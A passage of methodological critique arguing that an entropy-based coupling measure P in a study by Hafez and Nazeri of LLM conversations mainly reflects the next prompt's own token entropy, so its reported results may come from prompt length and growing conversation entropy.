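The way they compute P casts doubt on that conclusion. Mutual information requires pairs of values that occur together, but Hafez and Nazeri pool the tokens of different texts into a single collection. Writing + for pooling, the numerator of P is

H(S+A) + H(S') − H(S+A+S')

The next prompt is usually much shorter than the conversation before it. Suppose the conversation and answer contain 4,000 tokens and the next prompt 40, or about 1% of the total. Adding the prompt barely changes the entropy of the pool, so the last term nearly cancels the first, and the numerator is close to H(S'). For a prompt with a given entropy, its relation to the conversation can change the numerator by at most 0.08 bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with a probability of 1%. The numerator differs by this amount between a prompt that uses the conversation's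 tokens in the same proportions and one that shares no tokens with it.

P is therefore roughly

P ≈ H(S') / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S'))

Entropies of 8.8, 6.2 and 5.7 bits for the conversation, answer and next prompt give a P of 0.275 and a ΔH of −3.1, which match the reported averages. Three freely chosen numbers can easily fit two averages, so the match shows only that the explanation is plausible. With these values, replacing an on-topic prompt with an equally varied one on a completely different topic would change P by at most 0.004, compared with a normal standard deviation of 0.029.

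In the experiment, P, ΔH and the backward uncertainty each detected all nine disturbances, while the forward uncertainty detected one. Hafez and Nazeri interpret this as a sign that the disturbances made the earlier conversation harder to infer from the next prompt. But the same pattern would appear if the inserted messages were simply shorter than the teachers' usual prompts. A prompt with less varied tokens lowers H(S'), which lowers P and ΔH and raises the backward uncertainty, but hardly affects the forward uncertainty. The inserted messages were all about 40 words long, and the usual prompts may have been longer. Inserting sensible remarks of the same length and variety would show whether P responds to incoherence or to short messages.

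Hafez and Nazeri also found that P slowly declined over 200 turns with GPT-4o-mini, and they suggest that the coupling was weakening. But S contains the whole conversation, so its entropy tends to grow as new topics bring in new words. That increases the denominator of P, so P can fall even if every answer is as relevant as the first.
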